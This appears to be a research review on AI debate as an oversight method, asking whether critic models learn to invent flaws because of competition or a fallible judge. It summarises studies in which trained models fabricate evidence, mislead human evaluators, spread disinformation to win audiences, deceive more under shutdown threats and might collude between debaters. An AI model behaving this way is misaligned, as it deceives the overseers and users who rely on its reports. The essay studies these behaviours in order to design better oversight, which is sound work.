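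Researchers need about 350 debates in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between bluffing rates of 30 and 40 per cent. That is not an unusual amount of data. The MATS team published too few transcripts, covering 20 problems at six stages of training, but a single training step produced 512 debates.

Even a positive *d* could have another cause. Solutions that convince the judge may be clearer or shorter, which could affect how Bob attacks them. The experiment described earlier is a stronger test because it varies only what the debater is told about the judge. The researchers would also have to include real information about the votes during training, because a critic that had never seen it could not have learned to use it.

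Researchers could also distinguish gambling from exploitation by generating many critiques of each solution and comparing the average and spread of the judge's probabilities after bluffs with those after honest critiques, as described earlier. They could then train a second critic that is rewarded only for winning a majority, to test whether the incentive to gamble has any further effect. If the theory of contests applies, the second critic should use more high-variance bluffs than the first when behind and fewer when ahead.

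## Whether competition or a weak judge produces the bluffing

A critic that invents errors in correct solutions has been rewarded for beating a rival and for convincing a judge that makes mistakes. Either the competition or the judge's mistakes could teach it to bluff. If the judge's mistakes are the cause, any training that rewards a model for convincing that judge should produce bluffs, even without a rival, and the theory of contests would explain little of what trained critics do.

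### An experiment that could separate the causes

Comparing a debate with a proposer that trains alone does not isolate the effect of competition, because the critic also adds a new role and gives the judge more to read. At DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues gave even the lone proposer, Alice, a nominal rival. They told her in the prompt to expect scrutiny from an opponent called Bob, and told the judge that Bob, who was absent, would win if she was wrong.

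A cleaner experiment would train only critics, on a fixed set of solutions, so no proposer could adapt or reply. After each critique, the judge would estimate the probability that the solution is wrong. In one group, each critic's reward would be that probability. In the other group, two critics would attack the same solution without seeing each other's work, and the judge would assess each critique separately. The critic whose critique received the higher probability would earn 1 and the other 0. Only the second reward depends on beating another critic, so if the second group bluffs more, competition adds to the bluffing. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a judge that has the correct answers. If both groups stop bluffing, the bluffs depended on the first judge's mistakes.

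Bob's situation in DeepMind's setup is closer to the first group's than it seems. For any given solution, his share of the votes just measures how well he convinced the judge. Competition affects him only because Alice learns to write solutions that resist his attacks and, in the longer version, replies to them.

Models would learn many of the same tricks from either reward. If the rival critics are copies of one model, a critique that does better than 70 per cent of the model's other critiques gets an average of 0.7 under the second reward, so anything that sways the judge increases the reward in both groups. But competition can make the increase from a small trick much larger. Suppose most critiques of a solution leave the judge's estimate between 29 and 32 per cent, and using capital letters raises the estimate for a typical critique from 30 to 33 per cent. The first reward rises by only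 0.03, while the second rises from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

In the closest published comparison, Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose the better of two solutions. The winner earned 1 and the loser 0, and neither solution could include criticism of the other. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, although both methods used the same number of judgments. This would fit a reward that magnifies small advantages. However, the judge's task also changed, from deciding whether an answer was correct to deciding which of two was better, and the researchers did not examine whether the winning solutions made bolder claims.

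### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two drafts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, read both drafts, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. In the first training method, El and Zou fine-tuned the model only on the draft that the majority preferred. In the second, they also trained it to predict the thoughts that the simulated people wrote down.

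To measure misconduct, El and Zou gave GPT-4o the source material and the model's text, and asked whether the text misrepresented the product, spread disinformation or caused other kinds of harm. They checked 20 examples of each of five kinds of misconduct by hand. The human labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 examples for four kinds, and on 16 for the fifth, encouraging unsafe behaviour.

El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and that a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The sales and vote gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model. The first pair mixes results from two training methods and the second mixes results from two models, so the table matches each gain with the misconduct of the same trained model.

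| Task and model | Trained on | Choices won against the untrained model | Texts with misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Sales, Llama | Choices and thoughts | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | Choices | 50.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices and thoughts | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
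| Social media, Qwen | Choices and thoughts | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | Choices and thoughts | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

*Misconduct here means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.*

The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it found the same rate before and after training. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much better supported. It went from about 17 posts to 49, and all three checks gave similar results. But Llama spread less disinformation on social media after training, even though it won more readers.

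The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not increase and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou did not train a model with an audience that rated one draft at a time, so they cannot show that competition caused the changes. The competition also differed from a debate because the same model wrote both drafts, neither draft could respond to the other, and neither started behind. This training would reinforce a trick that regularly wins over the audience, but it gives the model no particular reason to gamble. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose even though customers chose the trained model's pitches barely more than half the time, so success with customers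 does not easily explain the increase.

Telling a model that it can lose seems to have little effect on how often it deceives without training. In *Lying to Win* (2026), three models never deceived in a game with no stated threat. Defining an outcome as a loss raised the deception rate to 1.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.3 per cent for a Qwen model, while GPT-4o stayed at zero. Threatening to shut the model down raised the rate to 27 per cent for Gemini and 42 per cent for Qwen. Lying more also does not always help a model win. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), the stronger models without extended reasoning lied more when the instructions allowed deception than when they didn't mention it, but won 66 per cent of the time rather than 80.

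### Misleading an evaluator without a rival

Researchers had already seen models learn to mislead evaluators in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually rewards a model according to a second model's prediction of human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about stories and another to write programs. People had a few minutes to judge each answer. They approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With one reward model, people accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers about the stories, up from 41 per cent before training. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence.

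Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the story experiment. The training code had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When they repeated one of the story settings with a newer model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the exploitation disappeared. The exploitation did not return when they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, so the missing text was not the only cause. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

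The flawed experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary training on human feedback produces deception, but it did put the model in a position similar to that of a critic facing a correct solution. The model usually couldn't find the true answer, and the evaluator couldn't check what it said, so the main thing the model could learn was how to persuade.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured false certainty more directly, by testing a shopping assistant before and after it was trained for immediate user satisfaction. The user wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant had about it. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

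| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant thus became much more willing to make a definite claim without evidence, although it had no opponent. Liang and colleagues also estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Its claims matched these beliefs less closely than before, which suggests that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

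The experiment closest to debate training is by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Small Qwen models acted as prosecutors in cases from London's historical criminal court, the Old Bailey. Over three turns, they tried to persuade a larger model, acting as a juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and there was no defence lawyer. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward was

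*p*₃ − *p*₀,

where *p*₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting and *p*₃ is the probability after the third turn. This reward is linear.

After 100 training steps, the prosecutors invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one. They also became much more persuasive. Against a juror who began at 10 per cent, the smaller model raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. When Wei and colleagues compared speeches, adjusting for case difficulty and prompt, false information was among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with success, but the reward did not favour them.

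Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes. Wei and colleagues took false claims that the prosecutor models had invented earlier and asked the models whether each was true of the case. Models further into training more often labeled the same false claims as true. But training the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly did little to reduce their use of misleading tactics when those tactics earned reward.

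The prosecutors also bluffed more when they started further behind. The smaller model invented evidence in 73 per cent of cases after training with a juror who began at 50 per cent, and in nearly all cases after training with one who began at 10 per cent. The linear reward gave it no reason to gamble, but it could gain up to 90 percentage points from the second juror and only 50 from the first. Starting further behind could therefore increase the reward for bluffing even without a rival. If trained critics turn out to bluff more when they are behind, this may have the same cause and would not by itself show that they are gambling.

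Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared two rewards while keeping the training method and data the same. In the first run, a Qwen model answered primary-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and was trained to prefer those it accepted. Over two rounds of training, the share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while only about 20 per cent were correct. In the control run, which rewarded answers that matched the correct one, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose slightly. Zhou did not measure how boldly the model wrote, but the control links its more convincing errors to rewarding the judge's verdicts rather than to training in general.

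Changing how the judge worked had a similar effect. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before considering the model's, it accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers instead of 72 per cent. Training with this judge kept the rate at zero. However, the judge could solve most of these problems itself, and the method would protect it less on questions it couldn't answer.

### What a rival adds or redirects

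A judge that can be fooled is therefore enough to produce invented evidence and false certainty, even without an opponent. No experiment shows that competition makes models bolder when the judge, task and role stay the same, though the faster exploitation in DeepMind's two-solution run is a reason to suspect that it sometimes does. The weakness of the judge is still the better explanation for trained critics' bluffs so far, because the models in the studies by Liang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues developed much the same habits without an opponent.

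An opponent mainly changes who makes the bold claims. At DeepMind, Alice stopped impersonating the judge once she faced a critic, but the critic learned to exaggerate and, when the judge was weakened, to invent errors. Suppose a model bluffs in 40 of every 100 solutions when it trains alone. With a critic, it bluffs in only 10 of every 100 solutions but in 60 of every 100 critiques. A user who sees only the solutions meets far fewer bluffs, but if there are as many critiques as solutions, the model's overall rate has fallen only from 40 to 35 per cent. Kenton and colleagues did not measure the overall rate, so we don't know whether their critic reduced bluffing or only moved it from solutions to critiques.

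Critics seem to invent flaws because they are rewarded for disagreeing. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, when untrained critics could agree with the proposer without losing, they missed real flaws more often than they invented them. They wrongly endorsed 7 to 20 per cent of proposers, depending on the pair of models.

Competition could still make a debater bolder when it needs a majority and has almost no chance of winning one honestly. None of these experiments tested that case. Wei and colleagues used a linear reward, with no majority threshold, and El and Zou paired drafts that started out even.

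## Debate rules meant to discourage bluffing

The critics in the DeepMind and MATS experiments could earn reward only by attacking, even when the solution was correct. One possible remedy is to ask the critic for probabilities instead of attacks and penalize overconfidence.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol meant to discourage bluffing. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends her answer by splitting it into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, but he never has to say where an error is.

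1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, about right or too high. She then splits the claim into subclaims, under an agreed rule for how they determine whether the claim is true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
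4. The protocol compares what these probabilities imply for the claim with Bob's earlier figure. On average, Alice gains the difference if she named its direction correctly and loses it if she didn't.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, the judge settles it. Alice gains or loses the gap between Bob's probability and the truth, again depending on whether she named the direction correctly.

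Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's, and later rounds count for more than earlier ones. Suppose Alice correctly says that a program works, and Bob puts the chance at 60 per cent. She says this is too low and names two subclaims that must both be true. If Bob gives each a 95 per cent chance, independently of the other, he implies about 90 per cent for the program, and Alice gains about 0.30 before weighting. He can stay consistent by giving each subclaim 77 per cent, but then she gains 0.23 when the judge confirms the subclaim she picks.

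This protocol addresses the premise that bluffs often survive rebuttal. It is meant for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false step. In a simplified version, the argument is split once into 1,024 steps, and Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. If Alice picks a step and says he is too pessimistic about it, she usually gains 0.001 but loses 0.999 in the one case in 1,024 where the step is false, so her average gain is zero.

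An honest Alice can rely on the protocol only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can cause an error of at most ρε in the probability of the main claim. Suppose a claim requires ten subclaims, all of them true. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He then gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true but the main claim no chance. An error of 10 points in each subclaim causes an error of 100 points in the main claim, so ρ is 10. If the claim is instead that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is only 4.

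The protocol can therefore reject a correct mathematical proof in which every step is essential, even if both debaters know it is correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for less exact evidence. Instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice. If she answers only 80 per cent of questions correctly, a Bob with somewhat more computation can hold her average reward to about 80 per cent of the reward that honesty guarantees when stable arguments exist. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's earlier definition of stability.

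These guarantees assume that Bob can match what Alice knows. If he can't, the penalty for false certainty may not work. In the last round alone, for example, Bob might think a subclaim is 70 per cent likely to be true, while Alice knows whether it is. She always names the direction of his error correctly, so he loses 0.42 on average if he says 70, but only 0.30 if he says 100. False certainty brings a larger loss when Alice can choose among many such claims. With ten independent ones, Bob loses 0.97 on average if he calls them all certain and 0.69 if he says 70 for each. But he loses only 0.50 if he says 50 for each, so the rule can also reward him for being vaguer than he needs to be.

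### Small models that barely learned

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator, on a version of this protocol with questions about long passages. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash settled the final subclaims by majority vote. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, because the theory assumes that the estimator (Bob) has time to adapt to the prover (Alice).

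Neither model clearly improved in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, although the larger one completed only 120 rounds in four days. In a printed debate by the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims have little to do with the claims they are meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities are all close to 50 per cent.

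Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what the prover can learn through this kind of training. But the experiment provides little evidence about the incentives themselves, because the prover's behaviour hardly changed. It would probably have learned neither to bluff nor to be honest, whichever was rewarded more.

The estimator's reward also differed from the one in the theory, which penalizes the estimator by what the prover gains. Guan and Hou instead penalized it by the squared difference between its probability and the verdict on each subclaim. With reliable verdicts, this is a proper scoring rule, so the estimator does best by reporting its honest probability, whatever the prover does. The estimator's failure to become well calibrated is therefore better evidence of a learning problem than of a bad incentive. Noisy verdicts made learning even harder. Guan and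 Hou also used short debates and did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

A more direct test would need no training. A capable model could write honest and bluffing arguments for the same questions, and researchers could compare the average reward each kind earns against a strong estimator.

### Replacing accusations with random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) drops Bob's probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose one subclaim to debate next. If the debate reaches a simple claim, the judge settles it, and Alice wins only if she was right about it.

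Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that the majority decides. If the majority doesn't support it, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or misdescribed. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least about a 26 per cent chance of hitting a false subclaim. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

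Bob, the critic, can only choose a subclaim or make an objection that a calculation can check, so he can't invent a flaw. This removes most of his opportunities to bluff when he is losing. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, so Bob gains nothing by bluffing against a correct answer. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier than in the earlier protocol, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

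The protocol is less effective at deterring Alice. A false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim. If ρ is 4 and they split claims five times, the guaranteed chance of catching her in one debate is only 1 in 1,024. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 repetitions, still far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims a judge would have to check if every claim had 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement as a black box.

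The rule against sensitivity excludes honest arguments about close cases. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, Alice may lose for saying so. She has to find a less sensitive argument or leave the question undecided.

### Penalties for false attacks

A designer who wants to keep ordinary critiques can instead penalize the critic when a check shows that its critique was false. This discourages bluffing by a critic that would otherwise have nothing to lose. Kenton and colleagues penalized their critic, Bob, for long critiques but not for false ones.

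The size of the fine involves a trade-off. Suppose a real objection gains Bob an average of 0.50 more than saying nothing, and an invented one gains him an average of 0.15 more. An average fine of more than 0.15 per invented objection would deter him from making them. If researchers can check only a tenth of debates, they have to fine him more than 1.5 each time they catch him.

But Bob often suspects a flaw without being sure. With an average fine of 0.25, he does best to stay quiet about any flaw he thinks is less than 17 per cent likely to be real. At 0.45, the threshold rises to 38 per cent. A heavy fine therefore suppresses tentative objections, which may be the only warning of a subtle error. Letting Bob state his confidence, and fining more confident claims more heavily, would reduce this problem.

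Someone must also recognize the false attacks. A judge that believed an error Bob invented is unlikely to penalize him for it. A program could compare his quotations with Alice's solution and catch the fabrications that fooled DeepMind's weakened judge, but it would miss his true but irrelevant complaints about skipped steps.

The fine's effect also depends on who receives it. If it goes to Alice, the game stays zero-sum, but she gains a reason to call every objection false. If nobody receives it, the debaters' combined reward is higher when they avoid checks.

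### Who gets the last word

Changing the order of speeches makes it harder to bluff when nobody can reply. The MATS critic exploited having the last word. But if the proposer, Alice, speaks last instead, Alice gets the same opportunity, as happened on Arcadia Alignment's Lean proofs.

If both sides make their last statements at the same time, neither can wait to hear the other's case before making an unanswerable attack. But both can still bluff in that last statement, and neither can respond to new evidence in the other's. Elasky and colleagues had the proposer and critic write each round of speeches at the same time, but the judge always read the critic's second. Removing the rebuttal speeches made no measurable difference on their code and logic problems. Because they did not train the debaters, this result doesn't show what would happen once a critic had learned to exploit the last round.

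An uncertain ending gives every speech some chance of a reply. In the earlier example with a linear reward, Alice had to expose 62 per cent of Bob's bluffs when a careful speech would earn him 0.30. If she exposes 90 per cent of the bluffs she can answer, each of his speeches needs at least a 69 per cent chance of a reply. If that chance is 69 per cent for every speech, about 2.2 more speeches follow any given one on average. In a hopeless position, where Alice had to expose 92 per cent of the bluffs, even a guaranteed reply would not be enough, because she would still expose only 90 per cent.

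Another possible rule forbids new claims in the last speech. This would have stopped the MATS critic's late attacks if the judge enforced it. But it would also prevent a critic who notices a real error late, as some of Arcadia Alignment's critics did after withdrawing several mistaken objections, from raising it.

### Paying a critic to concede

Letting a debater concede does little to discourage bluffing if conceding earns no reward, as was the case for Bob in DeepMind's debate setup. A rule that rewards conceding could give a losing critic a safe alternative to making a risky claim.

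Suppose Bob gets an average reward of 0.15 for inventing an objection to a correct solution. If conceding gives him 0.20 and Alice 0.80, he does better to concede, and the rewards still add up to one. However, he will also concede when Alice is wrong if he expects a real objection to earn him less than 0.20, so flaws that are hard to explain go unreported.

The reward for conceding has to be higher when the judge is easier to fool. If Bob earns 0.40 by inventing objections, he must earn more than that by conceding, which leaves Alice less than 0.60 for a correct solution. She might earn 0.50 for a wrong solution if the judge accepts only half of Bob's real objections. The gap between her two rewards is then too small to teach her much, so a concession rule works best with a judge that already rejects most bluffs.

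If the judge declares a draw whenever it is undecided, a debater who expects to lose can earn half the reward by confusing the judge. Allowing draws also didn't help in the preliminary trial by Kenton and colleagues.

### Letting debaters choose sides, and letting both win

A critic that can agree with a correct answer, as in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, doesn't start at a disadvantage. Their critic took its position before either side argued and could not change it afterwards.

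Compared with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer alone, debate clearly improved judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge and made no clear difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarizing them.

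The judges still relied heavily on the critic. On programming problems with two Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it recognized correctly, was 88 per cent when the critic was right and 47 per cent when it was wrong. Some of this gap is probably because critics make mistakes on harder problems, as Elasky and colleagues point out in their blog post. But a judge that follows its critic this closely would be easy to exploit if training rewarded the critic for persuasion.

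A rule planned for future training would reward the winner and penalize the loser when the debaters disagree. Debaters who agree would earn nothing if they were right and be penalized if they were wrong. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A debater whose invented objection convinces the judge a quarter of the time would earn −0.5 on average, so agreeing with a correct answer, which earns 0, would be better.

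Bob may also accept a wrong solution if he expects the judge to reject his objection. If a real objection has a 40 per cent chance of convincing the judge, raising it gives him an expected payoff of −0.2, so he should stay silent unless there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the error will come to light and he will lose 1. Alice earns nothing from a correct solution that Bob accepts, so she gains more from one that is correct but looks wrong to him. This gives her some reason to avoid solutions that are easy to follow.

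The larger objection is that the debaters may collude. If both can earn high rewards in the same debate, they may gain more by ignoring each other's errors than by exposing them. Under the planned reward, agreement carries no penalty unless someone discovers that both debaters are wrong. If the judge has to discover this, both debaters benefit from convincing it that they are right. Collusion doesn't require a secret agreement, because one model plays both roles and training can favour whatever raises its combined reward.

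Cooperation is safer when the shared goal is accuracy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyses debaters who work together to lead a verifier to correct conclusions, and treats them as a single learner. But if the reward comes from a fallible judge, the shared goal becomes the judge's approval, and two cooperating debaters would then be much like one consultant. A commenter on the blog post by Elasky and colleagues similarly complained that their method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The team agrees that it isn't adversarial, and wants to train models under both adversarial and non-adversarial rewards.

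In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) let two expert models argue only for answers they believed, and held debates where they disagreed. This did better than a single expert on six tasks. Because the models never have to defend an answer they think is wrong, the rule could also reduce bluffing if being assigned a side is what teaches models to bluff. But if both experts believe the same wrong answer, neither argues for the right one.

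Debaters who can choose the same answer may also stop producing useful evidence. Researchers demonstrated this in 2026 with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four of each image's 36 squares. The debaters were search programs that looked for the best moves against this judge, and each chose a digit and revealed two squares. When both could choose the same digit at the start, they often agreed, and neither gained anything from revealing informative squares. Their answers were right about 94 per cent of the time, but a judge that couldn't see those answers was right only 58 per cent of the time, about the same as with random squares.

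The researchers then made the critic wait until all the squares were visible before naming its own digit. The judge's accuracy rose to 88 per cent, because the proposer again needed evidence for its answer. The rule also prevents the critic from criticizing the proposer's answer without offering an alternative. But the judge did slightly better, at 92 per cent, with a critic that never had to name a digit. The requirement could also keep a critic from objecting when it sees that an answer is wrong but doesn't know the right one.

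### Choosing the side with more to say

A different approach removes bluffs by accepting only arguments that the judge can verify. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* how a judge should then pick the winner. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually come with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must submit four historical examples. An economist who submits a false example loses immediately.

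Suppose one economist has 32 true examples available and the other has eight. Both can easily produce four, so the politician can't tell from those examples alone who has more. The politician can find out by favouring examples with some irrelevant feature, such as involving a country whose name has seven letters, because the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit.

In a more general version, the judge announces a random ranking of all possible submissions, and the side with the higher-ranked one wins. Each debater should submit its highest-ranked one, so a debater who is behind has no gamble available. If each economist submits a single example, the weaker side wins 20 per cent of the time, because it has eight of the 40 available examples. If each submits four, the stronger side can form 35,960 sets and the weaker side only 70, so the weaker side wins about 0.2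 per cent of the time.

This works when the debaters don't know each other's arguments. If they do, Heckett and Conitzer show that another rule, which favours a randomly chosen set of arguments, can reduce errors even faster as the stronger side's advantage grows. But finding the best rule for a particular debate can be very hard. Even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large case.

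The main drawback of these rules is that they reward the side with more arguments, even though that side may be wrong. A critic might have one counterexample that refutes a proof, while the proposer has hundreds of true but inconclusive observations supporting the proof. The proposer would usually win under a rule based on the number of available arguments. The judge must also be able to verify every argument, which the judges that fell for invented quotations could not do reliably.

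### Limiting how hard debaters optimize

The remaining option is to keep the reward but weaken the pressure to maximize it, so that training is less likely to turn an occasional gamble into a habit. One method, quantilization, has an agent choose at random from the best portion of its usual actions instead of always taking the best one.

Suppose a model normally bluffs in 2 per cent of its replies. If it chooses at random from the highest-scoring tenth of its replies, it can bluff at most 20 per cent of the time, even if every bluff scores higher than every honest reply. If it chooses from the highest-scoring half, the limit is 4 per cent. A model that always picks the highest-scoring reply could bluff every time.

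The image researchers tested this idea on six sets of images. They began with consultancy, in which a search program named what an image showed and chose all four squares. The judge had learned from random squares and did not adapt. When the program chose the most convincing squares instead of random ones, its answers were 3 to 23 percentage points less accurate. The strongest search found rare combinations of squares that misled the judge.

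Adding a critic largely prevented this decline. When both sides searched as hard as possible, the proposer's accuracy stayed between 4 points below and 2 points above its level with random squares. Even at its best setting, debate improved on random squares by less than 3 points. So the critic mostly acted as a limit on optimization, by keeping the proposer away from squares that fooled the judge. When the researchers trained judges on the evidence from each protocol, debate was no longer meaningfully better than consultancy.

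The result may depend on the task, because four random squares often reveal something about a digit, but four random lines from a novel rarely answer a question about its plot. The limit also applies equally to good and bad arguments. If a model finds a decisive counterexample in only 2 per cent of its replies, it will present that counterexample at most 20 per cent of the time when choosing from the best tenth.
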